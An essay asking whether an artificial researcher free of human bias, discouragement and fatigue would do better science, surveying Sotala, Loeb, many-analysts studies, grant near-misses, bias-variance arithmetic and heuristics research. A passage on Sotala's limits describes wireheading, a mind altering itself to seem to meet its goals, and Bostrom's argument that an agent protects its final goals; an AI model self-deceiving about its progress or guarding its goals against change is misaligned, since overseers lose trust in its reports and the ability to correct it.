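# Would an artificial mind without human biases, self-doubt and motivational limits be a better researcher?

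## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an artificial mind would do better research than a human being, and not only because it could calculate faster. Human researchers get bored and tired, lose heart when a project stalls, and defend theories on which they have built their careers. A machine need have none of these weaknesses, these writers say, so it should keep working for longer and reach true conclusions more often. Critics reply that some human weaknesses are useful, because doubt can lead a researcher to check a result and boredom can lead them to leave a hopeless problem.

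The idea predates the machines that now do research. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) is an early and unusually explicit statement of it, and astronomers, biologists and the builders of automated laboratories have since proposed their own versions.

### Bias, self-doubt and motivational limits

The claim groups together human biases, self-doubt and motivational limits, which can occur separately. A bias is a systematic tendency to err or lean in one direction, like that of a kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams heavy. A scale that reads heavy one day and light the next has random error instead. Averaging many readings can reduce random error but not bias, a point King (2026) makes about laboratory measurements in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

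Self-doubt is low confidence in one's own ability or conclusions, whether or not the evidence supports it. Motivational limits are boredom, fatigue, discouragement, procrastination and competing desires when they reduce effort on a task.

Bias, self-doubt and limited motivation can each occur without the other two. A chemist who is sure of a favourite catalyst, happily works on it every weekend, and blames each failed run on a dirty flask is biased but has no self-doubt and plenty of drive. A doctoral student who got six of the last ten derivations wrong, and therefore gives the newest one a 40 per cent chance of being right, has self-doubt without bias. The student is well calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches how often the student is right, and may also work late every night. A biologist may read data fairly and trust the reading, but lack motivation, finding cell counting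 so dull that a third of the slides go uncounted.

Removing one of these traits can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, if a chemist who explains away failed experiments no longer needed sleep, the chemist would run more experiments and explain away more failures.

### Sotala's three arguments

Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, wrote about digital minds, or minds that run on computers. One kind is the upload, a hypothetical human mind copied into software. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might be designed from scratch and need not resemble a human mind. The paper lists whatever might help a digital mind achieve its goals in general, not just in research, including faster hardware and easy copying. Three of its arguments concern human weaknesses, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

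One argument is about stamina. People suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and Sotala writes that a mind that did not get bored or tired with its work "would have a clear advantage over humans". Sotala describes two ways of giving an upload this advantage, both from the researcher Carl Shulman. Its operators could copy it while it was rested and keen, run the copy until it began to tire, then delete it and start again from the saved version. Or they could edit the brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. An AGI's designers might never build boredom in. Under the copying scheme, each fresh copy would remember nothing its predecessor had learned since the save. Sotala does not discuss this drawback, which matters much more in research than in routine work. Sotala also treats boredom as pure loss, without arguing that it serves no purpose.

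Sotala also argues that some human biases come from heuristics, or rules of thumb, that do the best possible job with the brain's limited computing resources. (Sotala cites Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, who argue that a biased mind can make better inferences.) For example, people tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they consider how fast it has grown so far and overlook reasons why the growth might stop. A digital mind might rewrite the heuristic, or at least check its answer before accepting it. As evidence, Sotala cites Keith Stanovich and Richard West's finding that people of higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along. Sotala infers that computational limits cause at least some human errors. The inference is fair but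 modest, since a correlation among people gives little idea of what a machine with a thousand times the hardware would do.

The remaining argument bears most directly on science. People may have evolved to hold beliefs that are socially useful even when false. For example, someone who sincerely expects to succeed finds it easier to recruit allies. People may even be built only to find respectable reasons for their first emotional reaction, and not to question their beliefs at all. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for searching for or judging evidence selectively to reach a favoured conclusion. Sotala concludes that if human reasoning leans strongly enough towards popular or self-serving theories, a mind without that lean could be "immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories".

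This seems the most powerful of the three, because extra time and computing power don't help a mind that uses them to make better excuses. It is also the most conditional, since it depends on how strong the bias is, and Sotala presents the evolutionary explanation as a proposal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) adds that an artificial mind need not care even slightly about things like reputation, which an evolved social creature might well care about. That supports the possibility of a detached researcher, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

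The strongest version of the claim is that an artificial mind could work without tiring, reason with methods too computationally demanding for a human brain, and have no stake in which theory prevails, and that each of these would improve its research.

### The limits Sotala sets

Sotala lists overcoming biases among the advantages that depend, to differing degrees, on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which they may not be. He cites Richard Loosemore's suggestion that a whole mind's behaviour might not follow in any tractable way from the behaviour of its parts. Intelligence might also turn out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. An engineer who removed one bias from such a mind could not be sure what else had changed.

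Changing a mind's motivation risks what Sotala calls wireheading, in which a mind modifies itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Sotala's example is an upload that escapes the stress of its friends' deaths by creating a delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards, the mind may no longer want to repair itself. A mathematical counterpart would be a system that registered the satisfaction of finishing a proof and stopped work without having produced one. The published paper lists wireheading among the risks, but when Sotala posted a draft online as *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, a commenter recommended it as a cure for motivation problems, perhaps with a separate copy of the mind judging when the working copy had earned its reward.

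A mind can also avoid self-deception and still be worse, after the change, at pursuing what it originally wanted. Sotala mentions that it could formally prove that a modification preserves its goals, or make modified copies and test them at length. Bostrom argues that a capable agent has a reason to protect its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He restricts the argument to final goals, since any intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. This restriction matters for boredom, because a researcher who gets bored with one method and tries another has dropped a subgoal and may want to solve the problem as much as ever.

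### Ego, careers and the machine scientist

Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, argues in *Our Future May Be Better with AI-Scientists* (2021) that ego makes scientists refuse to admit anomalies, because an anomaly suggests that they have missed something important. His main example is 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that behaved unlike any known comet or asteroid. Astronomers proposed icebergs of pure hydrogen or nitrogen, which nobody had ever seen, rather than consider that it might be equipment made by another civilisation. Yet in 2020 a telescope found an object called 2020 SO, which also showed an extra push from sunlight and no cometary tail. It proved to be a rocket booster that NASA had launched in 1966. Loeb expects an AI scientist to note the resemblance "objectively and without self-pity".

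The example is weaker than the general point. Astronomers knew that people had launched rockets, so a stray booster near Earth was never a strange idea, but nobody knows how common alien equipment is. Even a machine with no ego would need a prior belief about how likely the claim was before it saw the evidence, and if that likelihood were low, it would return to the iceberg explanations. Loeb also has a stake in the claim, because he wrote a bestselling book on alien technology.

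Loeb also mentions young scientists who avoid the subject for fear of harming their careers. This differs from ego, because the pressure comes from employers and funders, and even a perfectly humble person would feel it. Several later writers stress this institutional explanation. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper, attributes the neglect of slow, high-risk problems to incentives that favour safe, incremental projects, and speculates that autonomous AI scientists could take such problems on. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Urban Scientist*, writing that AI scientists, free from academic hierarchies, prevailing paradigms and funding incentives, can follow unconventional paths "without psychological or professional cost". Their own system fits this claim poorly, because it draws its hypotheses from a base distilled from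 more than 15,000 academic papers, and they trained its internal critic on the comments of human peer reviewers.

In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, Kitano (2021) proposes building an AI by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Kitano hopes such machines will escape both the cognitive limits and the social constraints of human science, but expects them to be expensive to run, so that their choice of problems will reflect the values of whoever pays for them.

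Such hopes are common among working scientists. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) examined how researchers write about AI's future in science and found two common goals: raising productivity by bypassing the limits of human time and attention, and increasing objectivity by avoiding human bias. They warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, although it reflects those of its developers and its training data.

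King, whose group built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, writes that AI systems are not constrained by fatigue, reputation or "attachment to a theory developed over an entire career". King also raises the main difficulty with this claim, which is that most AI systems learn from human writing and absorb human assumptions, fashions and prejudices along with human knowledge.

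That difficulty hardly arises in Sotala's paper, which divides digital minds into copied brains and designed ones. The systems now doing research fit neither description well. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and to reason. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by running code, reading the output and choosing the next analysis. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians now use such models to discover and prove new results, and can do in a day what once took weeks or months. In October 2026 OpenAI announced 372 results that solve open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science or make substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*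 (2026), the company said that a single agent, given a single prompt, had generated almost every one. These systems have no bodies that tire and no careers to protect, but they learned most of what they know about science from people with both.

### What "more effective" could mean

The simplest measure of a researcher is how many problems they solve. Stamina matters a lot by this measure, and OpenAI's 372 results are a count of this kind. King cautions against relying on such counts, because one deep explanation may contribute more than hundreds of narrow optimisations.

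A researcher can also be more effective by reaching fewer false conclusions. Stamina may make this harder, because running more tests without correcting for their number produces more flukes. An AI system can examine millions of variables and subgroups, and King points out that it will inevitably find patterns that look significant unless it corrects for the whole search or confirms the result independently. King also prefers a cautious estimate that represents the uncertainty accurately to an overconfident yes or no with the same average accuracy.

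Another measure is the quality of a researcher's questions. Choosing a question is a different skill from solving one that someone else has set, and King still counts it among the human strengths. Kitano would partly do without it. On Kitano's account, human scientists pick the projects they expect to matter. But a great discovery may depend on several earlier results that looked trivial at the time, so a researcher who always chooses the most promising next step can miss it by skipping those results. Kitano therefore proposes that machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without ranking them by expected value. If that worked, a machine could do well by this measure without being able to judge which problems matter.

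Finally, researchers can be judged by how much progress the whole scientific community makes. A thousand copies of one excellent researcher might each outperform any human but explore fewer approaches as a group, because they would all favour the same ones. Messeri and Crockett use the term "scientific monocultures" for fields in which one way of producing knowledge crowds out the rest. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI scientists built on language models and notes that cautious grant funding can narrow human science in the same way.

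### Three possible verdicts on a trait

Whether a machine should lack a human trait depends on what the trait does in humans. Some traits may simply be defects, which a designer can leave out to improve research without losing anything. A good candidate is the optimism Sotala describes, where people expect to succeed because that expectation attracts allies, even though it misleads them about the world.

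Alternatively, the trait may serve a useful function but do it badly. Boredom can lead a researcher to leave work that has stopped producing anything new, but it can also set in halfway through a box of slides that still has to be counted. Removing boredom would remove the benefit along with the bad timing. A machine would then need a functional equivalent, a mechanism that serves the same purpose whether or not the machine feels anything. King suggests something similar when he says that a research programme may stop when further experiments have low expected information value.

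The trait may instead be a response to a limit. A scientist with forty working years and one laboratory cannot test every hypothesis, so committing early to a hunch is often sensible. A machine that can run for centuries' worth of working hours, or in thousands of copies, may not need to. But the limit may remain in some cases, so each is worth checking. Kitano, who wants AI to search exhaustively, concedes that an AI scientist "is not free from resource limitation", and real experiments take time and materials however patient the experimenter is.

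The same trait can make a researcher more effective by one measure and less effective by another. For example, stubborn loyalty to a theory makes an individual scientist wrong more often, but it may also keep an unpopular theory under consideration until someone else finds the evidence for it.

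## How much do bias, discouragement and fatigue cost human researchers?

An artificial mind benefits from lacking a human weakness only as much as that weakness harms human researchers. Social scientists and economists have tried to measure the harm from bias, attachment to established views and discouragement, and their estimates are mostly modest or disputed. There is very little evidence on fatigue and boredom.

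### Same data, different answers

A good way to look for bias is to give many researchers the same data and the same question, so that any difference in their answers must come from the researchers. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts between them, the same records of football players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not.

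Much of this was probably honest disagreement, though it looks like bias. The teams had to decide which other facts about a player to adjust for, and they chose 21 different combinations. Some adjusted for the player's club and league, but the records gave only the club at the time of data collection, and many players had probably moved since receiving their cards. Analysts with no stake in the answer could reasonably disagree about this adjustment. More expert teams disagreed about as much as less expert ones, and so did teams whose methods their peers rated highly.

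Silberzahn and colleagues also tested for bias directly by asking each team's leader, before the team saw the data, how likely they thought the effect was. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the final estimates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The leaders' beliefs at the end of the analysis had a correlation of 0.43 with the estimates, so they seem to have changed their minds to fit their results, as they should. But with only 29 teams, the margin of error around 0.14 runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. The teams also had less to gain from a striking result than most researchers do, because they knew that other analysts would see their work and that publication didn't depend on what they found.

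Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, extended the method to 100 published studies. They took one claim from each, and 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses of the original data, at least five for each claim. About 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. The analysts all agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. The size of the effects varied more than their direction. Only about a third of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size in Cohen's d, which expresses, for example, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

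Experiments held up better than observational studies, perhaps because they leave an analyst fewer choices. That is consistent with honest disagreement among analysts, but honest disagreement alone should have put their estimates above the original about as often as below it, and they were more often below. The published effects were systematically larger, with a median of 0.43 compared with 0.35 in the reanalyses, a difference of about a fifth. The means differed more, at 0.73 and 0.49.

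The cause of this lean isn't clear. Aczel and colleagues point out that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. The lean could also arise without anyone being biased. The project selected claims that rested on a statistically significant result. If journals prefer to publish such results, analyses that happened to yield large estimates will be overrepresented in print, and fresh analyses will tend to yield smaller ones. Even an impartial artificial mind would add to the problem if it sent its papers to the same journals.

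Economics has produced similar results. A team including Douglas Campbell and Abel Brodeur retested 17 non-experimental papers from the *American Economic Review*, using alternative analyses that expert reviewers rated at least as valid as the originals. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), an average of 51 per cent of these tests were statistically significant, ranging from 0 to 93 per cent for individual papers. Economists in an accompanying survey overestimated how well the results would hold up, but they could predict which papers would do best.

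Removing analysts' bias would stop their results from leaning in one direction, but most of the variation between analysts would remain, because an impartial analyst must still choose one analysis from several good ones. AI agents have the same freedom, and Yang (2026) found in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* that relabelling identical data changed their conclusions. One remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which a single analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. People find this tedious, so a machine might help more here by not tiring of the work than by being impartial.

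### Does ideology predict findings?

Immigration is a more politically divisive subject than football refereeing. In an earlier experiment, Nate Breznau and colleagues asked 158 researchers in 71 teams whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams all used the same data and produced 1,253 estimates. Each researcher had already said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results.

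Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the effect of ideology by adjusting for the teams' choice of statistical model, through which ideology affects the results. For example, a team could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number of people arriving each year. Five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in estimates between teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it. The gap was 0.085 on the scale of the estimates, with a standard error of 0.031, which is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd.

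Before any adjustment, though, the gap was much smaller. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, but there were only nine anti-immigration teams. The groups differed more in the share of their estimates that were negative and statistically significant, which was 11.9 per cent for anti-immigration teams and 2.8 per cent for pro-immigration teams. The average gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, an adjustment they justified by saying that a discipline may shape both its members' politics and their methods.

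Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines left four teams each alone in a category. The model estimates the effect of ideology by comparing teams within the same category, so these four teams, whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis, dropped out of the estimate. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions.

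Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88 per cent of them, using a more lenient threshold for significance than usual. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found an effect in three of them, each either Borjas and Breznau's preferred version or a close variant of it. A commenter on the Stats and Society post raised a different objection, that nobody can be sure which answer a supporter of immigration would want. Some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

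The critics seem to have the better case, given the small raw gap and the handful of anti-immigration teams. But even if Borjas and Breznau are right, ideology and all the adjustments together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in the estimates in their main model. Nearly all of the disagreement would have remained if a politically indifferent machine had replaced every team. Nobody's career depended on this experiment, though, and ideology could matter more where the stakes are higher.

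### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Loeb blames scientists' egos for their refusal to take anomalies seriously, and the physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea in the life sciences. From 12,935 elite researchers, they identified the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They mapped the small subfields in which each had worked, using an algorithm that compares the keywords, titles and abstracts of papers. They then compared changes in those subfields after the death with changes over the same period in similar subfields whose stars had lived, to account for trends that would have affected the subfields anyway.

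After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent on average. The additional papers came mostly from outsiders, not from the star's rivals within the subfield. They drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude in the working paper that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

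These results suggest that a dominant scientist can hold a field back, but they don't show whether the scientist was stubborn, because a death removes a person's opinions, reputation and seats on grant panels all at once. Outsiders might stay away from a star's field even if the star would have welcomed a rival theory, and the record of papers and grants would look the same as if the star would have fought it.

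Azoulay and colleagues could test part of the gatekeeping explanation because they knew who had sat on the panels that award grants. They found little sign that the stars themselves had used money or editorial power to keep people out. The prospect of challenging a famous expert seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. The stars' collaborators did do some gatekeeping. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered the field when surviving collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals. On stubbornness, Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

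An artificial mind without an ego might still deter outsiders from entering its field. If outsiders stay away because they don't expect to compete with the best researcher in a field, they may also stay away when that researcher is a machine, even one that would abandon its theory as soon as someone refuted it. The size of the effect may also differ outside the life sciences, since most life scientists work in small, fairly separate subfields.

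### Losing a grant by a little

The best evidence on discouragement comes from people who only just failed. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who had applied for a major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The NIH funds applications whose review scores meet a cutoff. Applicants who narrowly miss it and those who narrowly meet it are of nearly equal merit, so if their careers later diverge, the funding decision is probably the reason.

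Narrowly missing a grant predicted a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. That's a heavy loss from a difference in scores that may have been little more than luck. Discouragement explains only part of this loss. A scientist without a grant may have to close their laboratory even if they want to continue, and a machine that never got discouraged would still need funding for its experiments. Some of those who disappeared may also have continued their research in industry or with other funders.

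The near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the narrow winners, which is surprising because the winners had the funding. In the years that followed, roughly 16 per cent of the near-miss scientists' papers became hits, meaning that they were among the most cited in their field, compared with roughly 13 per cent of the winners' papers.

Selection could explain why the near-miss group later did better. If rejection drove out its weakest members, the average of the rest would rise without anyone having improved. Wang, Jones and Wang tested this by removing the narrow winners with the weakest later records until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. The test is severe because they in effect assumed that rejection drives out exactly those who would have done worst, and real discouragement can't be that selective. The near-miss group still did better. Selection on ability therefore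 seems unable to explain the whole difference, and the setback may have improved the work of some who persisted.

It remains unclear how the rejected researchers who stayed went on to succeed. They may have worked harder, rethought a weak project, or been free to drop a plan that a grant would have tied them to. Of these, only the extra effort would depend much on feeling the rejection. Their success also can't be assumed to make up for the loss of those who left, because nobody knows what those researchers would have discovered.

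### Fatigue, boredom and self-doubt

Stamina is the most intuitive argument for artificial researchers, but it has the least evidence behind it. There seems to be no study of fatigue, boredom or self-doubt in research comparable to the experiments on bias or the near-miss study. Such a study would be hard to do. Scientists who work late also differ from those who go home in ambition, family life and the state of their projects, so a comparison of the two groups would provide little evidence about the effects of tiredness. Self-doubt would be even harder to study, since researchers may have good reason to doubt work that is going badly.

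A machine that ran continuously would work 168 hours a week, more than three times as many as a person who works fifty. But that difference comes more from people's need for sleep and a life outside work than from boredom or fatigue on the job. The extra hours also help less when the next step is to wait for cells to grow.

Tired people also make slips, and some of these should show up when others redo their calculations. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* reports such a check on 25 psychology articles whose authors had shared their data. At first, 16 of the articles contained at least one number that was off by more than 10 per cent. After the checkers asked the authors for help, 37 of 789 numbers (about 5 per cent) were still off by that much, but the articles' conclusions did not appear to be affected. The main cause was unclear reporting of the analysis,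 so slips from fatigue can explain only part of this small error rate. However, these authors may have been more careful than most, and redoing a calculation can't reveal that someone got bored and stopped collecting data early.

Limited effort may also make bias worse. Borjas and Breznau suggest an innocent explanation for the effect they report: developing an analysis takes effort, so researchers stop looking for alternatives sooner when they find a result they like. A tireless machine could keep looking, but it would still need a reason to. If it stopped at the first satisfactory answer, it would make the same mistake.

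### What institutions already correct

Scientists know that they are biased, and they limit the damage with procedures such as blinding, which means hiding information that could sway a judgement. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts, identical except for the conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version in which student activists had greater well-being. Blinding reviewers to the result while they judge the method prevents this bias.

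Reviewers in the immigration experiment read descriptions of other teams' models without knowing the results or who had proposed the models. Borjas and Breznau found that these reviewers gave the moderate teams the highest marks on average. If the politically committed teams did choose worse models, the reviewers noticed. But the reviewers may also have been marking down unusual models, which are sometimes right.

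Preregistration addresses another opportunity for bias by having researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the data, so they can't try ten analyses and report the one they like. Some journals also use Registered Reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the result. This removes much of the reward for a striking finding. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* argues for adopting Registered Reports in preclinical neuroscience.

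Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce or eliminate the gap between original and reanalysed effects, but to do little about the variation among analysts' results, because a plan made in advance is only one of several reasonable plans. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an easy change in procedure would remove much of the bias that an unbiased machine is supposed to remove.

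Replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data, catches some of the errors that get through. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of articles from 2018 and 2019, covered 177 attempts to reproduce earlier work. By their authors' own definitions, 95 succeeded, 36 failed and 8 had mixed results. The other 38 were reported too poorly for the reviewers to assess. A failed replication gives other scientists a reason to stop relying on the original result, but it doesn't prove that the original researcher was biased, since a small study can go wrong by chance.

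Open argument helps too. In the football study, the team leaders' beliefs differed widely when they submitted their final reports, but moved closer together after the teams had read and debated one another's work. The standard deviation fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale.

A machine researcher should therefore be compared with a group of people who check one another's work, and an impartial machine would improve on the group only where those checks fail. They often do, partly because checking takes so much labour. Aczel and colleagues needed 457 analysts to re-examine 100 claims, and most published claims never get anything like that attention. Machines could make such checking routine by supplying cheap labour, even if they were as biased as the people they replaced, provided they didn't all share the same bias.

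## Can a bias make a mind more accurate?

An unbiased researcher can still be inaccurate. For a single weighing, a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams heavy is better than one that is right on average but often off by 300 grams in either direction. Random errors cancel out only over many attempts, and researchers often have to reach a conclusion after a few.

### How bias and variance add up

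Statisticians often measure inaccuracy by expected squared error. This is the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, averaged over all the samples of data that a researcher might happen to collect. It breaks down as follows:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. Variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their average from one sample to the next. Irreducible noise is randomness in what the researcher wants to predict, such as tomorrow's temperature, and no method can remove it. This noise is absent when the target is a fixed quantity.

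Suppose a quantity has a true value of 2, and an instrument measures it with random noise of variance 9, so a typical reading is off by about 3. One researcher reports a single reading unchanged. This estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 9. A second researcher always halves the reading. The halved readings average 1, so they have a bias of −1, which adds 1 to the expected squared error. But halving the readings also halves their spread, which cuts the variance to a quarter, or 2.25. The second researcher's expected squared error is therefore 3.25, little more than a third of the first's.

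With 100 readings to average, the unbiased researcher's variance falls to 0.09. The second researcher's variance falls too, to 0.0225, but the bias stays the same, so the total is 1.0225. Halving now makes the error eleven times as large. The change comes between the sixth reading and the seventh:

| Readings | Error of the plain average | Error of the halved average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.25 |
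| 6 | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.0225 |

Halving works here because the true value is close to zero. With a single reading, it reduces the error for any true value between about −5.2 and 5.2. If the true value were 20, the halved reading would have an error of 102.25, much larger than that of the original reading. A researcher therefore needs some reason to think the true value is close to zero before halving the reading.

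It is also a crude bet, because the best multiplier depends on the amount of data. For a true value of 2, the best multiplier is 0.31 with one reading and 0.98 with 100, so the ideal bias gets smaller with more data. Calculating the best multiplier also requires the true value, which is what the researcher is trying to find.

### Simple rules against complex models

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, used this arithmetic to defend human rules of thumb. In one example, they fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it matched the sampled days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. More flexible curves followed accidents of the sample, a problem called overfitting. In a simulation where the true curve had degree 3, a curve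 of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve was flexible enough to match the true one.

Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. Someone using the rule ranks the clues by how often each has given the right answer on its own. They go down the list until a clue separates the two cities (only one has a top-division football team, say), choose the city it favours and ignore the remaining clues. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, instead gives every clue a weight and allows for overlap between them.

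Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression on 20 data sets covering subjects from house prices to the lifespans of mammals. Regression did better on the cases used to set its weights, with 77 per cent correct against 75. Take-the-best did better on new cases, with 71 per cent against 68, and used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

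Three percentage points is a small lead, and regression was sometimes a weak benchmark. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. Collins points out in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* that there were only 57 schools, half of which served as training data. The regression had to set weights for 18 variables from fewer than 30 observations, so its failure was unsurprising.

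Take-the-best has also outperformed more complex methods. Nick Chater and colleagues found that a neural network and other complex methods were more accurate than take-the-best on the city task once these had been trained on more than 40 per cent of the cities. But the test included the cities used for training, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) reports that it also beat three well-known learning algorithms at most sample sizes on four of the 20 data sets. All four were small, the largest having about 80 cases. Brighton and Gigerenzer add that hardly any statistical method is better than another in every setting.

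Gigerenzer and Brighton's analysis also suggests that the claim in their subtitle, that "biased minds make better inferences", is slightly misleading. They compared take-the-best with a version that allows for overlap between clues, in two artificial environments where they knew the truth. Take-the-best was more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. In both, the difference came almost entirely from variance rather than bias. The benefit comes from a restriction that keeps a method from fitting every accident in the data. Such a restriction often adds some bias, but accuracy still improves if variance falls by more.

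### Ignoring evidence or discounting it

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can outperform more complex methods but deny that ignoring information is the best policy. Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a prior belief and updates it using data. They proved that a certain Bayesian model turns into take-the-best when the prior belief becomes infinitely strong, so that no data could change the parts of the answer the prior governs. The same model turns into ordinary regression when the prior becomes infinitely weak.

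Models between these extremes use all the data but discount some of it. On the same 20 data sets, Parpart and colleagues found that models with a medium-strength prior did best every time. They also repeated the comparison between take-the-best and ordinary regression on house prices, where take-the-best did better with 20 training cases and worse with 100.

An artificial researcher that could calculate freely should still lean towards some answers before seeing the data, but usually less rigidly than a human rule of thumb does. The simulations show that a good medium strength exists for each data set, but not how to choose it, and a researcher in a new field has to pick one before knowing how well it will work. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) offers a compromise, a form of regression that pulls its weights towards the answer a simple rule would give, so the rule serves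 as a starting assumption that enough data can override.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

A mind with no leanings at all could not learn anything beyond what it had already observed. Suppose a chemist tests three of four new compounds in water, and all three dissolve. Of the 16 possible patterns of results for four compounds, two fit these results, one in which the fourth compound dissolves and one in which it doesn't. If the chemist began with no leanings, treating all 16 patterns as equally likely, these two are still equally likely, so the tests provide no information about the fourth compound. Even after a million such tests, a guess that the next compound will dissolve would be no more likely to be right than a guess that it won't.

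David Wolpert proved general versions of this in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged equally over every possible world, no method of learning predicts unseen cases better than any other. Some methods can still be better in practice, because most of those possible worlds are chaotic and nobody seriously thinks they are all equally likely to be ours. The theorems imply that a method works when its assumptions suit the world it is learning about. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point when they write that all inductive processes "make bets".

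An artificial researcher therefore can't be free of bias in the broadest sense, since it must favour some patterns over others before the evidence settles the matter. Sotala concedes that a system without suitable predispositions would be "lost in the sea of possibilities". But the theorems give no reason to prefer human assumptions. People evolved to make guesses about food, weather and one another, and a machine might well have better assumptions about proteins or prime numbers.

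### Would a mind with more resources need fewer biases?

Defenders of the artificial researcher usually reply, as Sotala does, that some human rules of thumb only make up for a slow brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) develop the most careful version of the idea behind this reply in *Resource-rational analysis*. They try to explain human thinking, including many of its errors, as the best possible use of limited time and computing power. They borrow a standard from AI research called bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program would do better on the same machine. The best program for a slow machine may make systematic errors that the best program for a fast one would avoid.

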